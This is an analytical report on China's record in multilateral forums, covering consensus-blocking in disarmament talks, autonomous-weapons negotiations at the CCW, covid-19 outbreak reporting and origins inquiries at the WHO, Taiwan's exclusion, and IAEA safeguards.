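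The United States has not signed the UN Cybercrime Convention, although Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of the EU's members have. The General Assembly resolution that adopted the treaty also ordered talks on a supplementary protocol to consider additional offences. Washington considers those talks premature because the treaty has not yet been tested in practice, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.

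The protocol gives China another chance to secure provisions it could not get into the treaty. China's August 2026 proposal covers terrorism, extortion, online gambling and intellectual property, according to Anjum and Abdalla. It would also criminalize deliberately spreading false information using artificial intelligence. Providers of advertising, technical support and payment services could be liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their services.

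The offence of spreading false information goes further than China's position in 2023, when it left Russia and others to propose most such offences. Russia's new draft is broader still and includes offences involving extremism and historical content, as well as a catch-all clause for other harmful acts. The EU wants evidence of a gap in existing law before governments add anything, and Britain and Norway have made similar arguments.

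The committee is due to meet in January 2027 under the rules it used for the treaty, so China and Russia would again need two-thirds of the votes if they cannot get consensus. Any text then goes to the conference of the treaty's parties, which cannot meet until the treaty is in force.

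## Blocking and agreeing in disarmament forums

When Iran refused to join a consensus on the cybercrime treaty, the committee voted instead. The main disarmament forums in Geneva do not vote on substantive matters, so one government can stop their work, often before anyone has drafted a rule.

A conference cannot start until its members adopt an agenda and confirm the rules of procedure. An expert group cannot meet without a mandate that sets its task and deadline, and it cannot report until all its members accept the final text. A state can object at any of these stages. An early objection is easier to defend in public because the objector can call it a point of procedure instead of arguing against the proposed rule.

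In 2026, Russia complained that observers, who include the European Union and campaign groups, used meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to accuse member states. The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia accepted the rules of procedure on condition that observers stop doing this. It warned that the decision would otherwise be "null and void", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026).

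The review conference, held every five years, opened on 16 November. Russia now demanded that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the conference could not adopt its agenda without Russia's agreement. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reported that six hours after the meeting stopped, its president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, was still trying to resolve the dispute. The dispute forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). A News reported that the conference never reviewed how members were applying the convention.

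### China and the fissile material treaty

China held up work at the Conference on Disarmament for several years in a dispute over a proposed ban on producing fissile material for weapons, meaning the highly enriched uranium and plutonium needed for nuclear bombs.

The Conference agreed in 1995 on the terms for negotiating the ban, but it did not open a negotiating committee until August 1998, three months after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons. The committee met for a few weeks and lapsed at the end of the session, because the Conference has to agree on its programme of work afresh each year. From 1999 China would not agree to revive the committee unless the Conference also negotiated a treaty against an arms race in space. The United States, which was developing missile defences, refused to negotiate about space, so each country could blame the other for the deadlock.

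China had military reasons for linking the two subjects. It had far fewer warheads than the United States, and a production ban would have limited how many more it could build. American missile defences would have given it a reason to build more. By linking the two, China avoided accepting a limit on its own arsenal while American defences remained unlimited.

In August 2003 China dropped its demand for negotiations on space and accepted that the Conference would only hold discussions on it. Negotiations on fissile material still did not start, partly because the United States said in 2004 that nobody could effectively verify a production ban. The United States later reversed that position, and in May 2009 China joined the consensus in the Conference to adopt a programme that included those negotiations.

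So did Pakistan, but it then held up the decisions on chairs and timetables that the programme needed, and the programme lapsed at the end of the year. Pakistan has opposed the negotiations ever since. It argues that a ban on future production would lock in the advantage of India, which has larger stocks of material and has been able to buy uranium abroad since a 2008 exemption from nuclear export rules.

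China was therefore a main cause of the deadlock for about four of the past thirty years. It may also have benefited from Pakistan's objection since 2009. The two are close military partners, and China is the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that has not formally declared an end to producing fissile material for weapons. These facts are evidence that China has an interest in delay, but not that it secretly objects to the negotiations.

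The Conference re-established five subsidiary bodies in 2025, but they could not agree on substantive reports. In *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Disarmament Machinery*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) still praised their discussions as in-depth and professional and called the Conference the "single multilateral disarmament negotiating forum".

### China's narrow ban on autonomous weapons

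Autonomous weapons are usually described as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. An expert group under the CCW has led the intergovernmental talks on them since 2017, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict.

In April 2018 China became the first permanent member of the Security Council to support a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The offer did not cover developing or producing them, and it depended on a narrow definition. China listed five features of such weapons:

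- They are lethal.
- They operate without human intervention or control throughout the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately.
- They learn from their surroundings and develop abilities beyond human expectations.

This definition would exclude a drone that chooses its own targets but returns when its operator recalls it. A ban on weapons with all five features would also add little to existing law, which already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. In 2022 China used much the same list to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones.

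China's other statements have been general. The South China Morning Post reported that at the previous CCW review conference in December 2021, China's ambassador, Li Song, urged great powers to "exercise restraint" in developing AI weapons. In a working paper for the convention's 2025 meeting, China (2025) called the CCW the most appropriate forum and asked for a balance between military security needs and humanitarian concerns, but proposed no specific prohibition. That meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation. China submitted no working paper to the expert group in 2026, judging by the list kept by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office.

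China also declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026, as did the United States, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). The declaration's principles included human oversight of AI-enabled weapons.

China abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. In October 2026, it was one of nine states that abstained in committee on a resolution calling for negotiations on rules. The resolution received 163 votes in favour, while the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The Straits Times reported that the French analyst Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde described China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

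The vote alone does not show why China abstained. China may object to strict rules, or it may want to keep the subject in the CCW, where it can block any decision, rather than give the Assembly a say. Russia also openly prefers the CCW, as does the United Kingdom, which has a better record of supporting disarmament treaties.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The CCW expert group had from 2024 to 2026 to draw up elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as governments commented. The group met for 30 days in all and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

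According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the resulting elements affirm that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. They require human judgement and control to ensure compliance, call for measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and cover responsibility when something goes wrong.

The group also agreed on a working description of the weapons that is much broader than China's 2018 definition. It depends on what a system can do, and the group rejected proposals based on a weapon's intended purpose or primary function. In den Bosch explained that a system falls within the description if people give it a category of targets and it selects which objects in that category to attack, according to a second United Nations transcript. On that reading, an operator's ability to recall a drone would not by itself exclude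 it.

China joined the consensus on the working description, which is a real change from a definition that almost no weapon would meet. But the description only sets the subject of the talks, so China could accept that a recallable drone is an autonomous weapon and still insist that the ban cover only weapons nobody can stop.

Other governments gave up more than China did, or stated their reservations more explicitly. Türkiye said it accepted the text as a technical reference and that the work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Austria said the result was well below its expectations because a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by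 AI before a strike.

In a short statement at the preparatory meeting, China welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules" on emerging technologies within the convention, and said it hoped the review conference would reach a "mutually acceptable mandate". Russia was more explicit, saying it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

### The review conference of November 2026

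Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol on AI weapons (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted five years of work on non-binding guidelines.

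A clear majority backed a protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters at the midpoint of the conference. If all 98 were among the convention's 128 parties, they would have exceeded the two-thirds majority (86) that the cybercrime committee could use.

The table shows how the mandate was weakened, as described in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

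| Stage | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| 23 October, Schialer's proposal | Negotiate, and complete a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; either a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
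| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal status left open |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so he has reason to present the outcome as a defeat. News reports match his account of the final wording. Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", and the mandate does allow the experts to recommend a binding protocol in 2028.

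The United States resisted a binding mandate, but diplomats said it looked for a compromise while Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, according to *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's account of a report in The Guardian. Campaigners blamed both governments in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Before the conference, a campaigner quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had accused unnamed "some states" of weaponising the consensus rule.

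China's role is harder to establish. Antena 3 lists China and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Løvold's account of the final bargaining, which took place behind closed doors and left no public transcript, does not mention China. According to Antena 3, the Guardian report also puts France and Germany among the opponents of a binding treaty, while IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, puts them among at least 50 countries demanding a strict timetable for one. Because press accounts conflict about France and Germany, Antena 3's brief reference to China deserves caution.

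The claim is consistent with China's 2018 offer and its September statement, but also with a government that expected Russia to object and could therefore appear flexible without giving anything up. China's abstention three weeks earlier fits either explanation. Negotiations on a protocol, if Russia and the United States accepted them, would be a stronger test because China would have to say which weapons it was willing to give up.

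The states that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW. Governments did this to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. China joined neither treaty, although it says it has helped more than 40 countries clear mines.

China abstained when the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, but joined in 2020, a year after President Trump withdrew American support. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists the treaty among the obligations it says China strictly observes. Joining required little of China, since each government judges its own arms exports under the treaty, but it shows that China sometimes joins agreements that other states adopted without its vote.

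### The Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences

The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits most states not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its last two review conferences before 2026 ended without an agreed text, but China did not cause either failure. In 2015 the United States, with Britain and Canada, rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia rejected passages about Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had occupied.

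At the 2026 conference in New York, China called on 12 May for renewed commitment to the international consensus on nuclear disarmament, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). It also expressed concern about remarks in an unnamed non-nuclear state in favour of acquiring nuclear weapons. Both points place responsibility on other governments. They indicate what China wanted to discuss, but not what changes it sought to the conference's text or whether it would have withheld consent.

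### Who blocked what

The table lists prominent failures in forums that work by consensus, including the cyber security expert group of 2017.

| Year | What failed | Who objected | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Adoption of the nuclear test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament | India | Accepted the text and signed the treaty |
| 1999–2003 | Fissile material negotiations | China, while the United States refused parallel talks on space | Objector |
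| Since 2009 | Fissile material negotiations | Pakistan | Joined the 2009 consensus |
| 2013 | Arms Trade Treaty | Iran, North Korea, Syria | Abstained in the later vote; joined in 2020 |
| 2015 | Final text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | United States, Britain, Canada | Not an objector |
| 2017 | Report of the UN cyber security experts | Cuba; reportedly Russia and China | Reported objector |
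| 2022 | Final text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | Russia | Not an objector |
| 2026 | Opening agenda of the CCW conference | Russia | Did not back Russia's demand |
| 2026 | CCW mandate to negotiate a binding protocol | Russia; the United States resisted | Reportedly open to a protocol |

China clearly objected in one of the nine cases and reportedly in another. Russia clearly objected in three, two of them in the same week. The record does not support the claim that China is the usual cause of deadlock in disarmament forums.

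But the sample is small and consists of well-known failures. It leaves out proposals that sponsors dropped because they expected an objection, as well as texts that passed after a state had weakened them. It also leaves out governments that stayed silent because another had already objected, as China may have done on fissile material since 2009.

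## Outbreak information and Taiwan at the World Health Organization

In the disarmament forums, a state could block a rule it disliked. A state can also accept a rule and then withhold the information the rule depends on. In January 2020 China was a member of the World Health Organization (WHO) and had accepted its regulations on reporting outbreaks, but WHO still learned several important facts about covid-19 late.

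### The duty to report

Until 2007, governments had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever to the WHO, and the agency relied on them to report outbreaks. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that emerged in southern China in November 2002, was not on the list. China told the WHO about it in February 2003. Officials in Beijing kept hiding cases until April, when a military doctor exposed the concealment and the government dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor.

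The epidemic pushed the WHO's members to finish a revision of the International Health Regulations that they had been discussing for a decade, according to *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The report was part of a review the WHO commissioned after covid-19. The new text the members agreed on, *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), took effect in 2007.

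The new regulations cover any dangerous event, whatever its cause. Officials ask whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If they answer yes to any two of these questions, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must always report even one case of SARS, smallpox, wild polio or a new type of human influenza.

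The 24 hours start when the government has assessed the event, not when doctors first notice it, so a government that assesses an outbreak slowly can delay its report without clearly breaking the rule.

The WHO also gained the right to use press reports and other unofficial sources. It can ask a government to verify them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses help, the WHO may pass what it knows to other states. It cannot enter a country without consent, and the regulations contain no penalties.

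### What China reported in the first weeks

The table compares what happened inside China with what Chinese authorities disclosed. It draws mainly on *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), adapted from a book by Dali Yang, and on the WHO's timeline (WHO, 2020).

| Date | Inside China | What the authorities disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A laboratory in Guangzhou finds a new coronavirus in a Wuhan patient's sample | Nothing |
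| 30–31 December | Wuhan's health commission asks hospitals for their cases and demands secrecy | 27 cases of viral pneumonia, with no mention of a coronavirus |
| 1–3 January 2020 | A national health official tells the Wuhan Institute of Virology not to release its results | On 3 January officials brief the WHO on a pneumonia of unknown cause |
| 5–6 January | A Shanghai team sequences the virus and warns the health ministry; the national disease control centre raises its emergency level without announcing it | 59 cases and "no clear evidence" of spread between people |
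| 9–11 January | Two cases that a Wuhan hospital enters in the national reporting system disappear from it | A new coronavirus is the cause; the WHO receives the genome on 11 January |
| 14–15 January | The health ministry holds a confidential teleconference and sends provinces 63 pages of instructions | The risk of sustained spread between people is low |
| 20 January | | The disease spreads between people and has infected 14 medical staff |

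The WHO learned of the outbreak from public sources. On 31 December its office in China found a statement on the Wuhan commission's website. Its headquarters saw a translated Chinese media report on ProMED, an outbreak alert service, according to *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology for the US Congress (Lawrence, 2020). The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and again the next day. Unless China sent an earlier acknowledgement, its answer on 3 January was about a day late. On 4 January the WHO tweeted that China "has reported" the cases to it, which made a reply to an inquiry sound like a voluntary notification.

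The delay over the genome is easier to establish. Three government laboratories had sequenced the virus by 3 January, but the authorities released the genome only after the Shanghai team had published it on 11 January. Scientists elsewhere needed it to design tests and vaccines. The Associated Press uncovered the delay in an investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020). China then took at least two more weeks to give the WHO detailed patient data, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Officials Faced ‘Considerable Frustration’ With China’s Delays*.

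The WHO publicly praised China's openness throughout January 2020, which critics took as a sign that it was colluding with Beijing. South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* reported that recordings of the WHO's internal meetings suggest it was largely uninformed. Its officials complained privately about missing data, which the agency could not compel China to provide.

Wuhan's case counting also hid the spread of the disease. The first case definition covered only people with a link to the Huanan seafood market and their relatives. On 4 January the city began moving patients to a designated hospital, but only those exposed to the market. Doctors had already found an infected family with no link to the market. On 11 January the city's health commission announced that it had found no new infections since 3 January, a claim the narrow definition made much easier to support.

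Some of the failure lay within China's own reporting system. Gao Fu, the head of the national disease control centre, first heard of the outbreak through social media on 30 December. But the instruction to the Wuhan Institute of Virology came from the national health ministry. Associated Press' *China Confronts COVID 19* (2021) found that national leaders ordered preparations in mid-January while playing down the danger in public.

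On 22 and 23 January the WHO's emergency committee split evenly over whether to recommend declaring an international emergency, and several members said they had too little information. The WHO declared one on 30 January. Better data might have brought the declaration forward by a week, but it is less clear that governments would have used the time. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *Second report on progress* (2021) concluded that Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully in January, and that only a minority of countries made full use of the information they already had. It also called the WHO's power to check outbreak reports "gravely limited".

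China protested at the WHO's Executive Board that the reviewers were unfairly judging its actions from a time when officials were still trying to understand an unknown disease, according to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*. It pointed out that it had locked down Wuhan when only a handful of cases were known abroad. This defence is reasonable for December but weaker for 14 to 20 January, when the health ministry was preparing for an epidemic while telling the public and the WHO that the risk was low.

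Getting international experts into the country took longer still. A WHO team briefly visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January. Xi Jinping agreed to a larger mission on 28 January, China gave final approval on 9 February, and the mission began work on 16 February with a Chinese official as co-leader.

The WHO's members amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025, according to WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025). The amendments added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The WHO still needs a government's consent to investigate in that country.

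### The search for the origin

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, passed a resolution asking the agency to help find the source of the virus. China accepted the resolution. Weeks earlier it had condemned Australia's call for an independent inquiry. Also in May, it put duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley, saying the barley was sold at unfairly low prices.

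The WHO and China then negotiated the terms of a joint study. Chinese scientists would carry out the first phase, and foreign experts would review and build on their work. The team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members. The international members who travelled to Wuhan arrived on 14 January 2021, spent the first two weeks in quarantine and left around 10 February. Because both sides had to agree on a report, the Chinese side had a say in the conclusions as well as the evidence.

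The joint report, published in March 2021, concluded that the virus had probably reached people from bats through another animal. It called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" and treated frozen food as a possible route, an idea Chinese officials had promoted. The foreign experts had asked for the raw records of 174 early cases but received mostly summaries. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed further investigation. Fourteen governments, including the United States, Japan and Britain, criticised the study's delays and lack of access to data.

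In July 2021 the WHO proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China rejected the plan, and the WHO instead set up a standing panel of outside scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO).

In early 2023 researchers abroad noticed that China's disease control centre had uploaded genetic data from the Huanan market to an international database. Chinese scientists had collected the samples three years earlier. According to WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC*, the data were further evidence that animals susceptible to the virus had been at the market, but they did not settle the virus's origin. An investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) found that as early as 6 January 2020 health officials had closed the laboratory of a scientist who sequenced the virus.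 It attributed the freeze on research as much to infighting in China as to accusations from abroad.

SAGO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) appeared on 27 June 2025, with the names of 23 of its 27 original members. The group concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested a spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The WHO announced that China had still not shared three things it had asked for:

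- hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients
- more detail on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets
- information on the work and biosafety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories.

Accounts conflict on whether China provided the first item, the sequences. Health Policy Watch quotes SAGO's chair, Marietjie Venter, as saying that it had and that the other two items were outstanding. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* quotes Tedros as listing all three as missing. He added that other governments had not shared their intelligence reports on the origin either. China, however, holds most of the original evidence.

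In a reply on 30 June 2025, reported by CGTN (2025), China's health ministry said that SAGO had found nothing new and had reached no conclusion that contradicted the 2021 joint study. It also complained that "certain countries and individuals" had influenced the report and that some of the requests to China were groundless. The ministry was right that both reports favoured an animal origin. But the joint study had all but dismissed a laboratory accident, while Tedros said in 2025 that every hypothesis, including a leak, had to remain under consideration.

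China's refusals do not show that the virus came from a laboratory. A government might also withhold records to avoid blame for the wildlife trade, or because its officials risk punishment for releasing them. Without the records, outsiders cannot tell these motives apart.

### The pandemic agreement and its annex

China has been more cooperative in negotiating new health rules. According to the WHO, the World Health Assembly adopted the pandemic agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics, on 20 May 2025. China supported the text, which passed in committee the day before with 124 votes in favour, none against and 11 abstentions, including those of Russia, Iran and Italy.

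China gave up little by supporting the agreement, which gives the WHO no power to order governments to change their policies and no right to inspect laboratories or outbreak sites. Many other governments also wanted these limits, so the limits are poor evidence that China weakened the agreement.

Countries cannot yet sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement because they have not finished its annex on sharing pathogens (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). The annex would set out how countries hand over samples and genetic data, and what vaccines, tests and treatments they receive in return. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly extended the talks by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the African Group's and the European Union's rival plans from that summer. They differ on who should hold the samples and data, and on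 when a company that uses them should owe something in return.

Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* describes a dispute between rich and poor countries over anonymous access to genetic data. Developing countries fear that companies could use their data without anyone knowing who owes them vaccines. Under the African plan, states or regions would keep control of their material, and manufacturers would need contracts to use it, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*.

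Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that negotiators were still discussing in September 2026 what a state must do once it detects a dangerous pathogen. That question bears directly on China's conduct in 2020. After another session in November, the WHO announced "significant progress" and planned three more sessions before the May 2027 Assembly, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). These accounts present the delay as a dispute between blocs in which China is not the main party.

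In May 2025, after President Trump had ordered the United States to leave the WHO, China also pledged the agency $500 million over five years. That is $100 million a year, compared with about $640 million a year from the United States in 2022 and 2023. The American withdrawal took effect in January 2026 and made China the largest payer of compulsory dues, mainly because of the formula that also sets its UN dues. The WHO still had to cut its planned two-year budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. China's pledge earned it goodwill when the WHO badly needed money, but did not replace the American funding.

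### How Taiwan gained and lost a seat

Taiwan's government, as the Republic of China, was a founding member of the WHO. In 1972 the World Health Assembly followed the UN and recognised the People's Republic as China's only representative. From 1997 Taiwan's allies asked the Assembly every year, without success, to admit it as an observer, which would let it attend and speak but not vote.

Relations between Beijing and Taipei improved after Ma Ying-jeou became Taiwan's president in 2008. Early in 2009 the WHO gave Taiwan a direct contact point under the health regulations, and that spring it invited Taiwan to the Assembly as an observer under the name "Chinese Taipei". Taiwan attended every year until 2016.

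Tsai Ing-wen became president in 2016 and, unlike Ma, did not endorse the formula under which both sides accept that there is one China but may differ on what that means. The WHO did not invite Taiwan in 2017 or in any year since, and the Assembly has declined repeated requests from Taiwan's allies to discuss an invitation. The director-general had sent the earlier invitations without a vote of the members and only as long as Beijing allowed it, so the WHO could end them by not sending another.

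Margaret Chan, a Hong Kong doctor whom China had nominated, was director-general both when the invitations to Taiwan began and when they stopped, so the change must be explained by Beijing's attitude to the government in Taipei rather than by her nationality.

The practical effect of the exclusion is harder to measure. On 31 December 2019 Taiwan's health authorities wrote to the WHO about pneumonia cases in Wuhan and mentioned that patients were in isolation. Taiwan later argued that this should have alerted the agency to transmission between people, while the WHO said the message was only a request for information. The agency had already found Wuhan's statement about the cases on its own that day, so a seat in the Assembly might not have changed much. *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19* (Su and Han, 2020) treats Taiwan as a case of a government responding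 from outside the agency. Taiwan recorded only seven covid-19 deaths in 2020, which weakens the claim that exclusion harmed its own population, but other countries had less access to what it was learning.

Events at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, took a similar course. ICAO recognised the People's Republic in 1971. In 2013 its Council's president invited Taiwan's aviation authority to the agency's assembly as a guest, again as "Chinese Taipei". ICAO did not invite Taiwan to the next assembly, in 2016, or to later ones. Taiwan manages a busy block of airspace but has to get ICAO's technical material indirectly. When China opened a northbound flight route near the middle of the Taiwan Strait in January 2018, Taiwan objected that nobody had consulted it, but it had no seat at ICAO where it could raise the matter.

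### Why China does not bargain over Taiwan

China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and requires governments that want diplomatic relations with it to end official ties with Taipei. A separate seat in an organisation of states would strengthen Taiwan's claim to be a state. Chinese officials argue that UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 settled the matter in 1971. The United States and others reply that the resolution decided who represents China and does not mention Taiwan. Beijing also cites Taiwan's contact point at the WHO and its occasional access to technical meetings, although Taiwan says it is often excluded from them.

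China has been willing to block UN missions elsewhere to defend this position. Two of the six Chinese vetoes that Foot and Haug count between 1971 and 2010 followed disputes over Taiwan. In January 1997 China vetoed military observers for Guatemala, which recognised Taipei, but relented ten days later. In February 1999, weeks after Macedonia had established relations with Taiwan, China vetoed an extension of the UN force stationed there. Neither mission threatened any Chinese interest other than the claim to Taiwan.

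China accepts Taiwan as a fellow member of international bodies when Taiwan's name and legal status there do not imply statehood. Both belong to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, whose members are "economies", and to the World Trade Organization, which admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory".

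## Accepting inspection of nuclear and chemical facilities

The WHO had to negotiate each visit to Wuhan separately. China has agreed in advance to inspections of its nuclear and chemical industries, under treaties that set out who may enter and what they may examine. It has since received hundreds of inspections. But when governments negotiated rules for more intrusive inspections, prompted by a suspected violation, China argued for making them harder to order.

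### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are the reports, measurements and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The state first gives the agency the design of each facility and a list of the nuclear material in it. The operator then keeps accounts of the material. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, its books should show 110 kg. From time to time the operator measures what is there. If the total is 108 kg, the measurement is 2 kg short, and inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the gap. The IAEA judges such gaps against 8 kg, roughly the amount of plutonium a state would need for a first bomb.

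Inspectors also check the operator's figures for themselves. They count containers, examine seals and camera recordings, measure a random selection of items and send small samples to laboratories. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and someone has emptied four to get 8 kg. If inspectors measure 60 cans at random, they have a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one empty can. Measuring 100 raises the chance to 94 per cent. Once a year the agency draws a conclusion about each state.

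These checks cover only material the state has declared. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites. In 1997 the agency's members responded with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it in full gives the agency more information and lets inspectors visit places where it has declared no nuclear material, usually at 24 hours' notice.

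### What China has opened to the IAEA

The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material (Hiroshima for Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, 2024). The Additional Protocol is optional, and 47 states had not brought one into force by mid-2025 (IAEA, 2025).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require safeguards in the five nuclear powers it recognises. The United States and Britain offered in 1967 to open civilian plants anyway, largely because West Germany, Japan and other industrial states feared inspections would disadvantage only their own companies. Under a voluntary offer, the nuclear power lists the facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA picks some of them to inspect. The government can later withdraw material from safeguards. The IAEA therefore limited its conclusion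 for 2024 to "selected facilities" in the five states, where it found that material had stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn as the agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

China was the last of the five nuclear-weapon states to offer to accept inspections. In September 1985, soon after the first inspection in the Soviet Union, a Chinese delegate surprised the IAEA's annual conference by promising to open some civilian plants "at an appropriate time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. China and the IAEA signed an agreement in 1988 that took effect on 18 September 1989, according to the IAEA.

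China signed an Additional Protocol in December 1998. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs points out in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that the protocol took effect in March 2002, before any other nuclear power's. But the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks states' nuclear policies, classes China's protocol as "partial". It mainly requires China to report on its nuclear trade and cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons, and does not give inspectors the wider access in the model text. Russia's protocol has similar limits. The American one is broader, but lets the United States refuse access on national security grounds.

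The ministry reports that China has now offered 30 facilities for inspection, including power reactors, research reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a fuel production line. The IAEA inspects far fewer, because its budget is limited and a clean result means little in a country that may lawfully make nuclear weapons elsewhere. The United States has offered more than 200 facilities, and in recent years the agency has inspected only one of them, a plutonium store in South Carolina. The small number of inspections in China is therefore not a sign of obstruction.

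China's offer has also given the IAEA a chance to work on safeguards for a new type of reactor. China built the reactor, and its fuel consists of hundreds of thousands of small balls that inspectors cannot count one by one as they do ordinary fuel assemblies. According to the ministry, China and the agency worked out a safeguards method together. The agency could use the same method if a state without nuclear weapons bought such a reactor.

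### The end of the plutonium declarations

In 1998 nine states, including the five nuclear powers, began to publish how much civilian plutonium they hold. The commitment is political, with no inspections or penalties. China first reported separated plutonium (plutonium extracted from used fuel) for the end of 2010, when it had 13.8 kg, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*. China sent its last declaration in September 2017 "in keeping with its commitment", according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). The declaration covered the end of 2016, when the stock had reached 40.9 kg.

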